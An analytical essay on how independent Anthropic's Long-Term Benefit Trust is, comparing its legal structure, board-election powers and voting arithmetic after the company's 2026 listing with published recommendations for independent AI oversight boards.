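# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust measured against recommendations for independent AI oversight boards

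## What the Long-Term Benefit Trust is

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people from outside Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. The trustees have the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board of directors through a special share of its stock, which earns its holder no money. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, reasoning that a company whose technology could greatly harm or help the public should not answer only to its investors.

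Whether the Trust can do that job depends a good deal on its independence. Trustees who owed their positions to management, or who could lose their powers whenever stockholders objected, would add little to an ordinary board. It is hard to judge the Trust's independence without understanding its slightly odd structure. The trustees neither run Anthropic nor sit on its board, and the Trust's only important asset is a share with no cash value.

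### Why Anthropic wanted more than a public benefit corporation

In an ordinary American company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. The directors choose and supervise the chief executive. Stockholders can also sue directors who fail in their legal duties, and companies often pay directors partly in stock so that they gain when stockholders do. Lawyers disagree about whether such directors may put the interests of customers or the public ahead of returns. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it took no side in that dispute but said that, whatever the law allows, the means of holding directors to account all push them toward the stockholders' financial interests.

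A public benefit corporation deals with part of this problem. It is a type of company under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated. Its directors weigh the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into the company's charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If an AI system would sell well but might also help people build weapons, the directors may lose revenue by holding it back and cite the charter as their authority.

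In 2023 Anthropic said that Delaware law permits this balancing. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company calls it a requirement. The stronger wording has limited effect because a duty to balance several interests does not fix the weight of any of them. A board that gave the public very little weight could still maintain that it had balanced them. Anthropic now also reports on how it pursues its purpose, though the report gives its readers no vote. In this Public Benefit Report, which it plans to publish every year, Anthropic (2026) assesses its own progress under five headings, and the trustees add a closing commentary.

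Anthropic said the public benefit corporation form left a gap. Directors have the latitude to serve the public, but only stockholders can elect them, remove them or sue them. The public therefore can't hold a director accountable for giving its safety too little weight, while stockholders can vote out a director who gives it a great deal.

Anthropic argued that AI differs from other products in the size of its externalities, which are the costs (such as pollution) or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that reflect what they stand to gain or lose, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. When externalities are small, directors can attend mainly to stockholders without much harm. Anthropic expected those of AI to be larger than any before, from threats to national security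 and economic upheaval to enormous gains in health. It also observed that the laws and norms that restrain other hazardous industries had not caught up with AI.

This is a reasonable case for letting someone other than investors choose directors, but it doesn't settle who should. An argument based on the public's interests would support a public regulator at least as well as it supports five trustees, when Anthropic's own board picked the initial trustees. The Trust did have the advantage that Anthropic could set it up without waiting for legislation.

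Anthropic did not expect the Trust to intervene in most of its daily decisions, where the company saw no conflict between public benefit and commercial success. The Trust was meant for extreme events. For example, it could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. If the trustees never visibly oppose the company, it is therefore hard to tell whether they are doing what the design intended or failing at it.

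### From the trustees to the company

The trustees control Anthropic through its board. They can use the Trust's Class T stock, which nobody else holds, to elect and remove certain directors. These directors, called "Class T directors" in the prospectus, fill a majority of the board's authorized seats. The board governs the company, and its most important power is the ability to replace the chief executive.

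The trustees influence Anthropic indirectly. They cannot order it to delay a model, but they can elect directors who they think would delay it in the right circumstances, and elect others if those directors disappoint them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the important decisions, and described the Trust as in effect a different kind of stockholder. The Trust votes for directors, as other stockholders do, but has no stake in the share price. The directors it elects serve the whole company and have to balance the same interests as the other directors.

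Class T stock carries no vote on the matters that go to stockholders generally. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes the stock's right to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, particularly those about AI's risks and its effects on society, according to Anthropic's July 2026 announcement of a new trustee. Notice and advice give the trustees a chance to speak before a decision, but neither lets them veto it.

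The Trust's right to elect directors began with one of five seats and grew on a schedule tied to the passage of time and to fundraising.

### A trust with no beneficiaries

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, a less common type in which the trustees serve an aim rather than named beneficiaries. In a more typical trust, a trustee might look after a house for someone's children, who could sue if the trustee sold it and kept the money. A Delaware statute allows purpose trusts. The Trust's aim copies the company's own. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its charter purpose and with regard for the people its conduct affects.

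Humanity is not the Trust's legal beneficiary, despite the phrase "for the long-term benefit of humanity", so a member of the public has no right as a beneficiary to sue the trustees for neglecting their work. Someone else must be able to enforce the Trust's purpose, and the Delaware statute lets a purpose trust's founding document specify who. Here that document is the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the Trust. Morley and colleagues explain that it gave the right of enforcement to Anthropic and to groups of its stockholders who had held a large enough percentage of the company's equity for long enough.

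This arrangement has a practical merit, because lawsuits against trustees are expensive, and the company and its large investors have both the money and a reason to pay attention. But investors have a much stronger motive to sue trustees who sacrifice returns for the public's benefit than to sue trustees who do nothing. Under the terms the lawyers describe, the outsiders most likely to object if the trustees became passive would have no right to enforce the trust.

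The legal documents also describe an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers. Its presence helps keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts. The documents call the other five trustees "Voting Trustees" to distinguish them.

### A corporate experiment

The Trust began as the Long-Term Benefit Committee, which Anthropic wrote into the documents for its Series A, an early investment round, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the interval to look for weaknesses in the legal structure and for suitable people to serve. When a later round, the Series C, closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock. It also created a board seat for the Series C and later investors to fill, so that the board would represent both investors and the company's mission.

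John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, designed and drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel. They worked with Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, of Harvard Law School and the firm Ethical Compass Advisors. The lawyers' published account is useful for understanding how the mechanism works, but they were describing something they had built for a client, and they offer little criticism of it. Wilson Sonsini has remained connected with the company, and its lawyers are listed on the cover of the 2026 prospectus.

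Both Anthropic and its lawyers called the Trust an experiment, and the company wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Anthropic wanted a Trust that nobody could get around when the stakes were high, but it doubted that anyone could get the design right on the first try. Part of its compromise was a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

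Anthropic has since described the Trust more guardedly. In 2023 it wrote that the Trust "is an independent body" of financially disinterested members. In the prospectus, it wrote that the Trust "is intended to operate as an independent body". The change may reflect only the care companies take with wording in documents that investors can sue over. Still, the later wording is more accurate, because a design can only aim at independence, and only the trustees' conduct can show whether it succeeded.

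### Trustees and directors in October 2026

The Trust had four trustees and an empty seat on 26 October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organization and is the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment on 21 October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, who left in August to take a senior job at Anthropic.

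The board of directors is separate from the Trust and has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 October by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held each seat and who had the right to fill it. Holders of common stock elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei. Investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust could fill the other four seats. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

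When Narasimhan joined the board, before Kreps left, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority. On 7 October they were three of the six directors, though the Trust still had the right to elect a majority. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could normally break a tie. Both lists predate the company's stock market listing, and either vacancy may have been filled since.

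### The stock market listing

Anthropic is now a public company. It filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and a public one, the S-1 registration statement, on 26 October. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic and some existing stockholders had sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering.

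The prospectus sets out five classes of stock. Members of the public can buy Class A, which carries one vote a share. Class N, mostly for business partners such as Amazon and Google, has the same claim on profits and almost no votes. Class F is a single share for Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, however many other shares exist. Those matters include the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats. Their share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in Founder LLC. Class T, the Trust's stock, is also a single share, but it has no expiry date. Class E goes to employees other than the founders and votes on only a few listed matters, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees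 together to overrule the Trust.

Anthropic made the Trust Agreement public as an exhibit to its prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists all 33 exhibits, which also include the agreement that governs Founder LLC. Less than three weeks earlier, loops had complained that the Trust Agreement was secret, and could only presume that it contained some way for a large majority of stockholders to dissolve the Trust.

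## What researchers recommend for an independent oversight board

There is no settled standard for how independent an AI company's oversight body should be. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces when it sets one up. It was published in April 2023, a few months before Anthropic announced the Trust. It defines an ethics board as any group whose job is to promote an organization's ethical behavior. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier had companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in mind, and they cared mainly about harm to large numbers of people, including unlikely catastrophes.

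The guide covers five questions about a board: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions (and whether they bind the company), and what resources it needs. For each question, Schuett and colleagues list options and discuss how each would affect risk. They call the guide a toolbox and warn that no single design suits every company. Listing an option doesn't mean they recommend it. For example, they list six possible responsibilities, including advising the directors, overseeing the release of models and protecting whistleblowers, but they don't rank them or say that a board needs all six.

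Researchers express preferences in their discussions, usually with a hedge, based on reasoning and a handful of cases. Google closed an advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022 when the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. These cases show how a board can fail, but there are too few to determine how much any one design feature matters.

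### Choosing and removing members

Schuett and colleagues think the choice of a board's first members can decide whether the board survives. The company's directors could choose them or set up a separate formation committee to do it. The authors lean toward a committee because the people choosing need enough time and expertise. They say a board is more independent if it appoints later members itself, since otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction through its appointments. They also list other ideas, such as letting the public suggest candidates, without recommending them.

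The researchers' firmest advice is about removing board members. They write that removal should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that nobody should be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. They do not say who should vote, which is a significant gap because a high threshold gives a member little protection if all the voters work for the company.

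The researchers also do not recommend a term length. They report that members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what Facebook and Instagram may leave up or take down, serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. A fixed term matters for much the same reason as a limit on removal. If terms are short and the company controls renewal, it can remove a critic by letting their term expire.

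### Expertise, information and money

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also favor a diverse membership, partly because people with different backgrounds are more likely to notice an unfamiliar risk. They see some value in seniority, especially on a board that can only advise, because executives may take a well-known figure more seriously. But they set no minimum for any of these. They observe that most existing boards have ten to twenty members, and that one member's conflict of interest can have an outsized effect on a smaller board.

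Board members need enough time to apply their expertise. The guide considers options ranging from full-time work to an hour or two a week, but it found no outside board whose members worked full time. Axon's board held two official meetings a year. More hours would help where cases are complicated and the stakes are high, but good candidates usually have other jobs.

Schuett and colleagues are more definite about how a board should get information. An outside board depends heavily on what the company shares, and the company may withhold information, present it misleadingly, send it late or bury it in long documents. They advise boards to combine several sources and check important claims against each other. They expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors (employees who check the company's own controls) and outside reviewers. They say hiring its own experts might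 make sense for a board short of time or knowledge, but it could also mean paying to repeat work the company has already commissioned.

A company that pays its oversight board directly can undermine it by threatening to stop, so the guide prefers indirect funding. Meta, for instance, pays several years of its board's budget in advance into a trust, which funds the board.

### Whether decisions bind

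Schuett and colleagues think a board whose decisions bind the company is likely to be more effective than one that only advises, and to be a more credible commitment to safety. They don't treat binding powers as a requirement, since they expect many companies to refuse. Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board with such powers that they knew of.

An outside board gets its authority from a contract. A company that ignores the board's binding decision breaches that contract and may have to pay damages, but nobody can physically make it comply. If a board has no legal power, its members can still publish their objections or resign in protest, and employees may threaten to leave.

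Procedure also affects how much power a board has. If too many members must be present for a valid vote, or if members need the company's permission to call an urgent meeting, the board will tend to do nothing.

### Nasdaq's definition of an independent director

Stock exchanges define independence more narrowly. Under Nasdaq's Rule 5605, an independent director cannot be an executive or employee of the company, or have a relationship that the company's board believes would interfere with independent judgment. Some ties disqualify a person regardless of the board's opinion. These include having worked for the company in the past three years, or having received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, apart from board fees and a few other exceptions. A person is also disqualified by being an executive, partner or controlling owner of an organization whose payments to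 or from the company exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's annual revenue, whichever is more. Many of these limits also cover a director's family members.

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent and requires those directors to meet regularly without management. Either a committee made up solely of independent directors or a majority of the independent directors, voting separately, must normally select or recommend board candidates. This rule does not cover a seat that someone outside the board has a legal right to fill. Anthropic is exempt from some of these requirements, and they apply to directors, not trustees, but they offer concrete thresholds that the ethics board literature lacks.

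Nasdaq's standard, though, is meant to ensure that directors can protect stockholders from management, so it does not count stock ownership against a director's independence. But a large holding would be a problem for a trustee who must weigh the public's interests against profits. The standard also considers past ties to the company but not future ones, so a director could go easy on management in the hope of a job there next year.

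### More recent recommendations

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, ask for more than Schuett and colleagues do. They want the body to have funding that the company cannot take back, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and control over its own membership, which should be drawn from around the world. They also want it to decide specific cases and publish its reasons, and the company to respond publicly even when the body has only given advice. Both are members of the Oversight Board, so they are recommending much of their own institution's design. They offer some evidence that it works. By the board's own count, it has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta has wholly or partly adopted about three quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. The count doesn't show how much those recommendations required Meta to change.

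*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler test based on who can remove a member and who pays them. It proposes a new body to judge what AI companies publish about who controls their systems. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove them, which settles a point Schuett and colleagues left open about whose majority should count. Their pay would come from a pool to which no contributor gave more than 20%. For supervisors working inside AI companies, the paper also recommends a waiting period before anyone moves onto the company's payroll, which would address a weakness of Nasdaq's backward-looking test. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and nobody has tried the proposed body.

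Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that a power to stop something is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. They point to Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years but never used its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023. Counting interventions would be misleading, however, since a well-run company may need few, so the researchers prefer to count decisions that changed after someone challenged them.

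European policy is less specific about independence. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A company can meet the chapter's standard for oversight by assigning oversight to a committee of its board of directors or to a "suitable independent body". The measure that sets this standard doesn't define independence. It is more useful on resources, because signatories promise that those responsible for managing severe risks will have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

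A board committee and an outside oversight body are not substitutes for each other. Fan and Nguyen, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, recommend that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the written safety policies of twelve developers and scored board committees and outside bodies separately. Anthropic was the only developer with a clear oversight body outside its board, but it scored 25% for oversight by a board risk committee, compared with 90% for OpenAI.

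### Does advice for ethics boards fit the Trust?

All this advice is arguably about the wrong kind of institution. An ethics board reviews decisions, such as whether to release a model, while the Trust elects the people who make them. At the end of their guide, Schuett and colleagues mention, as an idea for further research, that a company could let its ethics board appoint directors, but they don't say how the board should choose them.

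We think the objection is partly right. The advice on selecting and removing members, their ties to the company and their funding applies unchanged, because it concerns whether the company can pressure the overseers. That matters just as much when they elect directors as when they review models. Some of the other advice also applies directly, because the trustees receive notice of certain decisions and advise on others, much as an ethics board would.

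The advice on binding decisions needs more adapting. The trustees' choice of a director is binding, but the new director may disagree with them or trust the chief executive. So it makes more sense to ask whether the trustees can elect and remove directors promptly and without anyone's permission, and whether those directors act independently of management. Even fully independent trustees could elect the chief executive's friends to the board, so Nasdaq's definition of independence is most useful as a test of the directors they elect.

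Trustees who elect directors also need different expertise and information from someone reviewing a model's safety tests. They need to be good judges of people and of boards, and can probably manage with less technical depth. They still need some technical knowledge, or they would have to take the directors' word in any technical dispute. They also need to know how the board behaves, including what management told the directors, who disagreed and what happened next. Records of directors' meetings may be the most valuable information for the trustees, but Schuett and colleagues warn that an ethics board may find it impossible to get them.

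Schuett and colleagues discuss a company that overrides a single decision of its ethics board. One option they suggest is to let the company's directors do this if their vote matches the ethics board's majority. For a body that elects directors, the greater threat is that someone changes its powers or abolishes it.

More independence may not be better. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that people who can override investors and answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales in Israel and the territories it controls by not renewing a local company's license. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value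 during the dispute that followed, then enabled the local company to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. The directors had hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned and most of them left.

Fried and Reiter's argument is serious, but it rests on two companies, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had lasted about two decades without a public breakdown. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the article covers. Their argument suggests that independence should be scored separately from good judgment. A power to override the trustees makes them less independent and should lower their score for independence, even if Fried and Reiter are right that investors have good reason to want that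 power. Schuett and colleagues also accept that a powerful ethics board would itself need some oversight, but leave open who should provide it.

### A checklist

Combining the recommendations and adapting them to a body that elects directors gives eight items. Each needs one score for the written rules and another for what has happened, because good rules can go unused and decent people can make up for bad ones. None of the researchers set boundaries between the scores, so those are a matter of judgment. A score should be "unknown" where the public evidence doesn't settle it. Too many unknowns would count against a company, because Yoshino and Lemos put so much weight on published reasons.

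| Item | Evidence | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the board | On paper | Trustees can elect and remove a majority of directors without anyone's consent | They control a minority of seats, or need consent | They can only advise |
| | In practice | They fill seats promptly with directors independent of management, who have changed a decision or tested their power to do so | They fill seats slowly, or with no known effect on decisions | They leave the power unused, or elect management's allies |
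| Choice of trustees | On paper | Sitting trustees choose new ones, and the company can at most comment | Trustees choose, but the company can block a candidate | The company or its investors choose |
| | In practice | Trustees run their own search | Trustees choose among the company's suggestions | Trustees approve the company's choice as a formality |
| Ties to the company | On paper | Rules bar stockholdings and major business ties, and require a wait before a trustee takes a company job | Rules cover some of these | No rules |
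| | In practice | No trustee has had such ties or moved straight to a company job | A minority have, and disclosed it | Most have, or some concealed it |
| Security in office | On paper | Trustees have fixed terms of several years, and only fellow trustees can remove them, for misconduct | Terms are short, or fellow trustees need no reason | The company or its investors can remove trustees over their decisions |
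| | In practice | Trustees normally serve full terms | Several leave early, with no sign of pressure | The company forces out a critic |
| Expertise | On paper | Rules require technical, ethical and legal knowledge across the group | Rules mention expertise in general terms | No requirement |
| | In practice | Trustees cover all three and know how to judge a board | They have clear gaps | Nobody can assess the company's technical claims |
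| Information | On paper | Trustees can demand documents, question staff and get notice of major decisions | They have a right to some of these | They depend on goodwill |
| | In practice | They check management's account against other sources | They rely on management's briefings | They learn of major events late or from the press |
| Money and help | On paper | The company commits funds in advance and trustees can hire advisers | The company pays, but controls the budget | No budget |
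| | In practice | Trustees have enough time and their own staff or advisers | They get occasional help, or borrow company staff | They work unaided in their spare time |
| Protection from override | On paper | Nobody can reduce the trustees' powers without their consent | Only a large majority that includes outside investors can | Founders or management can do it alone |
| | In practice | Nobody has tried | Someone has won concessions by threatening to | Stockholders have overridden the trustees |

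## What electing a majority of directors lets the Trust do

The trustees can appoint and remove directors on Anthropic's board. Anything else they might want, such as delaying a model or replacing the chief executive, requires a vote of the directors. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) described the Trust as controlling the membership of the board.

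The Trust has less control over Anthropic than the power to choose most of a company's directors would normally give it, partly because directors don't have to do what the trustees want, and partly because the trustees don't have full discretion over all four of their seats.

### What the board decides

The Trust holds all of Anthropic's Class T stock, which is now a single share. Anthropic combined the previous 1,000 shares into one in September 2026, according to loops. This did not change the Trust's rights, because they belong to the class regardless of the number of shares. Those rights let the Trust elect four of the board's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the right to the fourth seat to February 2026.

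Under Delaware law, the board manages the company or supervises the people who do. It appoints the chief executive, can overrule him on any business decision, and can dismiss him without asking stockholders. It can also issue stock that the charter has already authorized and propose changes to the charter. A merger needs the board's approval and then a vote of the stockholders. The founders' Class F share carries a majority of that vote, so either the founders or a majority of the directors could block a merger.

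The board also has authority over safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests its models and what safeguards the dangerous ones need. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, which Anthropic has since revised, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The board could approve a change even if the trustees objected.

It is less clear who decides whether to release a particular model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. If there is none, management decides unless the directors step in. The directors can do so because the board outranks every executive, but they need to know about the problem in time and be willing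 to call a vote.

A 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gives the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive or someone he designates still makes the first decision. But the committee can stop a release itself, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade a majority of the company's directors to do it.

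Legal authority may not be enough in either company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. This test is sensible because directors give up little by delaying a model when sales are good, so a delay then is weak evidence of what they would do in a bad quarter.

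### Directors do not take orders from trustees

A director owes duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders as a whole, regardless of who elected that director. A venture capital firm can't require a director it elects to put the firm's interests first, and the trustees can't require a Class T director to vote as they say.

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to delay a model's release for three months, but a director they elected has read the test results and thinks the safeguards are adequate. The director should listen to the trustees, who may have noticed something the company missed. But if the director still thinks the delay is a mistake and votes for it only because the trustees asked, the director has failed to exercise independent judgment.

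Directors have wide legal discretion to agree with the trustees. When directors balance profit against the public's interests, Delaware's public benefit statute protects their decision if they are informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Under that standard, a director could usually defend either delaying a release or going ahead with it. Stockholders who dislike the balance would have trouble winning in court, and so would anyone who thinks the board has taken too much risk.

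If persuasion fails, the trustees can replace the director, and that possibility probably gives their advice more weight. But replacement is a slow way to influence an urgent decision. The trustees must find someone qualified, willing to serve and likely to see the matter differently, and the new director must then learn enough to vote responsibly. A company could release a model before that process is finished. The trustees therefore have most of their influence when they first choose a director, before they know which disputes will arise.

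Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", meaning the trustees. It could also be called a gamble on the character of the directors. The trustees are at a further disadvantage compared with the founders, because Dario and Daniela Amodei sit on the board and can argue and vote there, while the trustees depend on other people to do so.

### Whether the Trust can block a decision

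On 22 October 2026, four days before the prospectus became public, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trust could block important decisions, which a reader could easily take to mean that the trustees have a veto. Bilanz published the article, by Theo Francis, in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

Class T stock carries no general vote, so the Trust cannot vote when stockholders decide on matters such as a merger.

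loops, who read the charter in force shortly before the offering, did find one matter that needed the Trust's consent, which was the conversion of Class T stock into ordinary stock. Large majorities of several other classes had to agree as well. Delaware law offers similar protection: if a charter amendment would harm the rights of one class of stock, that class normally gets a separate vote on it. These are real powers to refuse, but they protect the Trust's own stock and give it no say over what Anthropic builds or sells. (They also don't rule out changes to the Trust by other routes.)

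The charter gave the Trust advance notice of some other important actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but not the right to veto them that investors in private companies often negotiate. loops presumed that the purpose of the notice was to let the Trust act through its directors.

A veto could also be in the Trust Agreement, a contract in which Anthropic could promise to seek the trustees' approval. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an earlier charter, treated the agreement as the likely source of most of the company's and its stockholders' power over the Trust. But Morley and colleagues, who drafted the original arrangement, described the power to elect directors as its foundation and mentioned no veto over the company's business. Adding a veto later would have fundamentally changed the design, and it would be strange for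 Anthropic to omit it from the description of the Trust's powers on the cover of its prospectus.

So the Trust almost certainly acts only through directors, except in matters that affect its own stock. The Journal's wording is defensible as shorthand, because a majority of directors can block a deal and the Trust elects a majority. But this does not mean the trustees could stop the deal by withholding a signature.

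### How a divided board would vote

In October 2026 the board had three Trust-elected directors, three other directors and an empty seat for the Trust to fill. If the six directors voted on a proposal to transfer a highly capable model to another company, and the three Trust-elected directors opposed it while the other three supported it, the vote would be tied.

On most boards, a proposal supported by only three of six directors would fail because Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present, which here means four. Three directors could therefore block anything that needed the board's approval.

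Under Anthropic's charter at the time, however, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. In this example, Dario Amodei has already voted for the transfer, so he would in effect vote for it a second time to break the tie, and the proposal would pass.

Now suppose the Trust-elected directors propose to delay a release, and the other three oppose it. Under the default rule the proposal fails on a tie, and the chief executive's extra vote would only confirm the result. With six directors, the Trust-elected directors therefore need the support of at least one other director to stop the transfer or impose the delay. The empty seat weakens the Trust by more than the loss of one of its four directors, because it also gives the chief executive the deciding vote.

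A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei would probably go differently, because his conflict of interest would prevent him from breaking the tie. If he stayed and voted, the result would be 3–3 and he would keep his job. If he left the meeting, as directors often do when their own position is under discussion, the three Trust-elected directors would win 3–2. So even with an empty seat, the Trust's directors had some chance of using the board's most important power.

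Filling the seat changes the arithmetic. The table shows what happens to the proposal to transfer the model, with everyone present.

| Board | Trust-elected directors | Other directors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six directors, chief executive breaks ties | 3 against | 3 for | Passes on his deciding vote |
| Six directors, no special rule for ties | 3 against | 3 for | Fails, 3–3 |
| Seven directors | 4 against | 3 for | Fails, 4–3 |
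| Seven directors, one Trust-elected director sides with the others | 3 against, 1 for | 3 for | Passes, 4–3 |

With all seven seats full, the four Trust-elected directors can block or pass anything that needs only the board's approval, if they all agree. If one of them votes with the other three directors, that side has the majority. The trustees therefore need to choose four directors who would keep voting together under pressure from management, which is much harder than choosing four who are only independent.

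It is unclear whether the tie-break survived the stock market listing. loops was describing the charter of a private company and expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the offering closed, and Anthropic did adopt a new charter. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from 27 October, covers several of the listed company's unusual board rules but not the tie-break, which is only weak evidence that the rule is gone. Delaware law requires a rule that gives one director extra voting power to be in the charter, so the version in force since the listing should show whether the tie-break remains. If it does, it will apply only when a director is absent, has to withdraw, or leaves a seat empty.

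### The fourth seat

The trustees fill four board seats, but their choice for one of them, the "designated" seat, needs further approval. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article about the prospectus, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the choice and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the trustees try to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. Zinner, who used the final prospectus, also reports an extra approval requirement for one seat, so Anthropic evidently kept the requirement when it went public.

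The trustees and the founders can each fill three of the seven board seats as they like. A majority takes at least four votes, so the designated director has the deciding vote whenever the two groups disagree.

Suppose the trustees want a new chief executive, but the designated director supports the current one. The other three Trust-elected directors vote to dismiss the chief executive, and the designated director votes with the founders' side. If all seven directors vote, the motion fails 4–3. The trustees then try to replace the designated director. They can't claim misconduct over a disagreement, so the nominating committee may refuse to approve the removal. The employees then decide whether the director stays, which in practice may also determine whether the chief executive keeps the job.

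How employees would vote is hard to predict. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about the dangers of AI, and they might well support the trustees in a dispute about safety. But they also work for the chief executive and usually own stock in the company. At OpenAI in 2023, an employee revolt helped bring Sam Altman back within days of his dismissal. Anthropic's rule gives employees a formal vote in a similar dispute, although only on one director.

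A reasonable argument for this check is that, without it, a few trustees who had lost their judgment or been captured could take over the company by replacing four directors. Putting the decisive seat to a wider vote makes that harder, but it also makes it harder for trustees with excellent judgment to act against a popular chief executive, which is one of the situations the Trust was meant for. Anthropic wrote on the cover of the prospectus that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, and "generally" probably refers to this condition.

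The trustees may once have faced another limit, because the charter before the offering implied, as loops noticed, that the Trust was party to a voting agreement that could have restricted how it appointed directors. Private companies often use such agreements to settle which investors fill which board seats, and the agreements normally end when the company goes public.

### A "controlled company"

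Nasdaq considers a company "controlled" if one person, group or organization holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, and its executives can sit on the committees that nominate directors and set pay, but it still needs an independent audit committee. These exemptions make sense for an ordinary controlled company, because its majority owner can already choose the directors and has little need for rules that protect its vote.

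KSL reports that Anthropic is a controlled company because of the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption that comes with this status to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominating committee. As an executive, she couldn't otherwise serve on it.

Anthropic created the Trust so that people outside the company would choose most of its directors. Because the Trust has that power, Anthropic is exempt from a rule that would have kept executives off its nominating committee. That committee can challenge the Trust's choice for the seat that decides whether the Trust has a majority. This arrangement oddly gives an executive a part in checking the trustees, who are meant to provide a check on executives.

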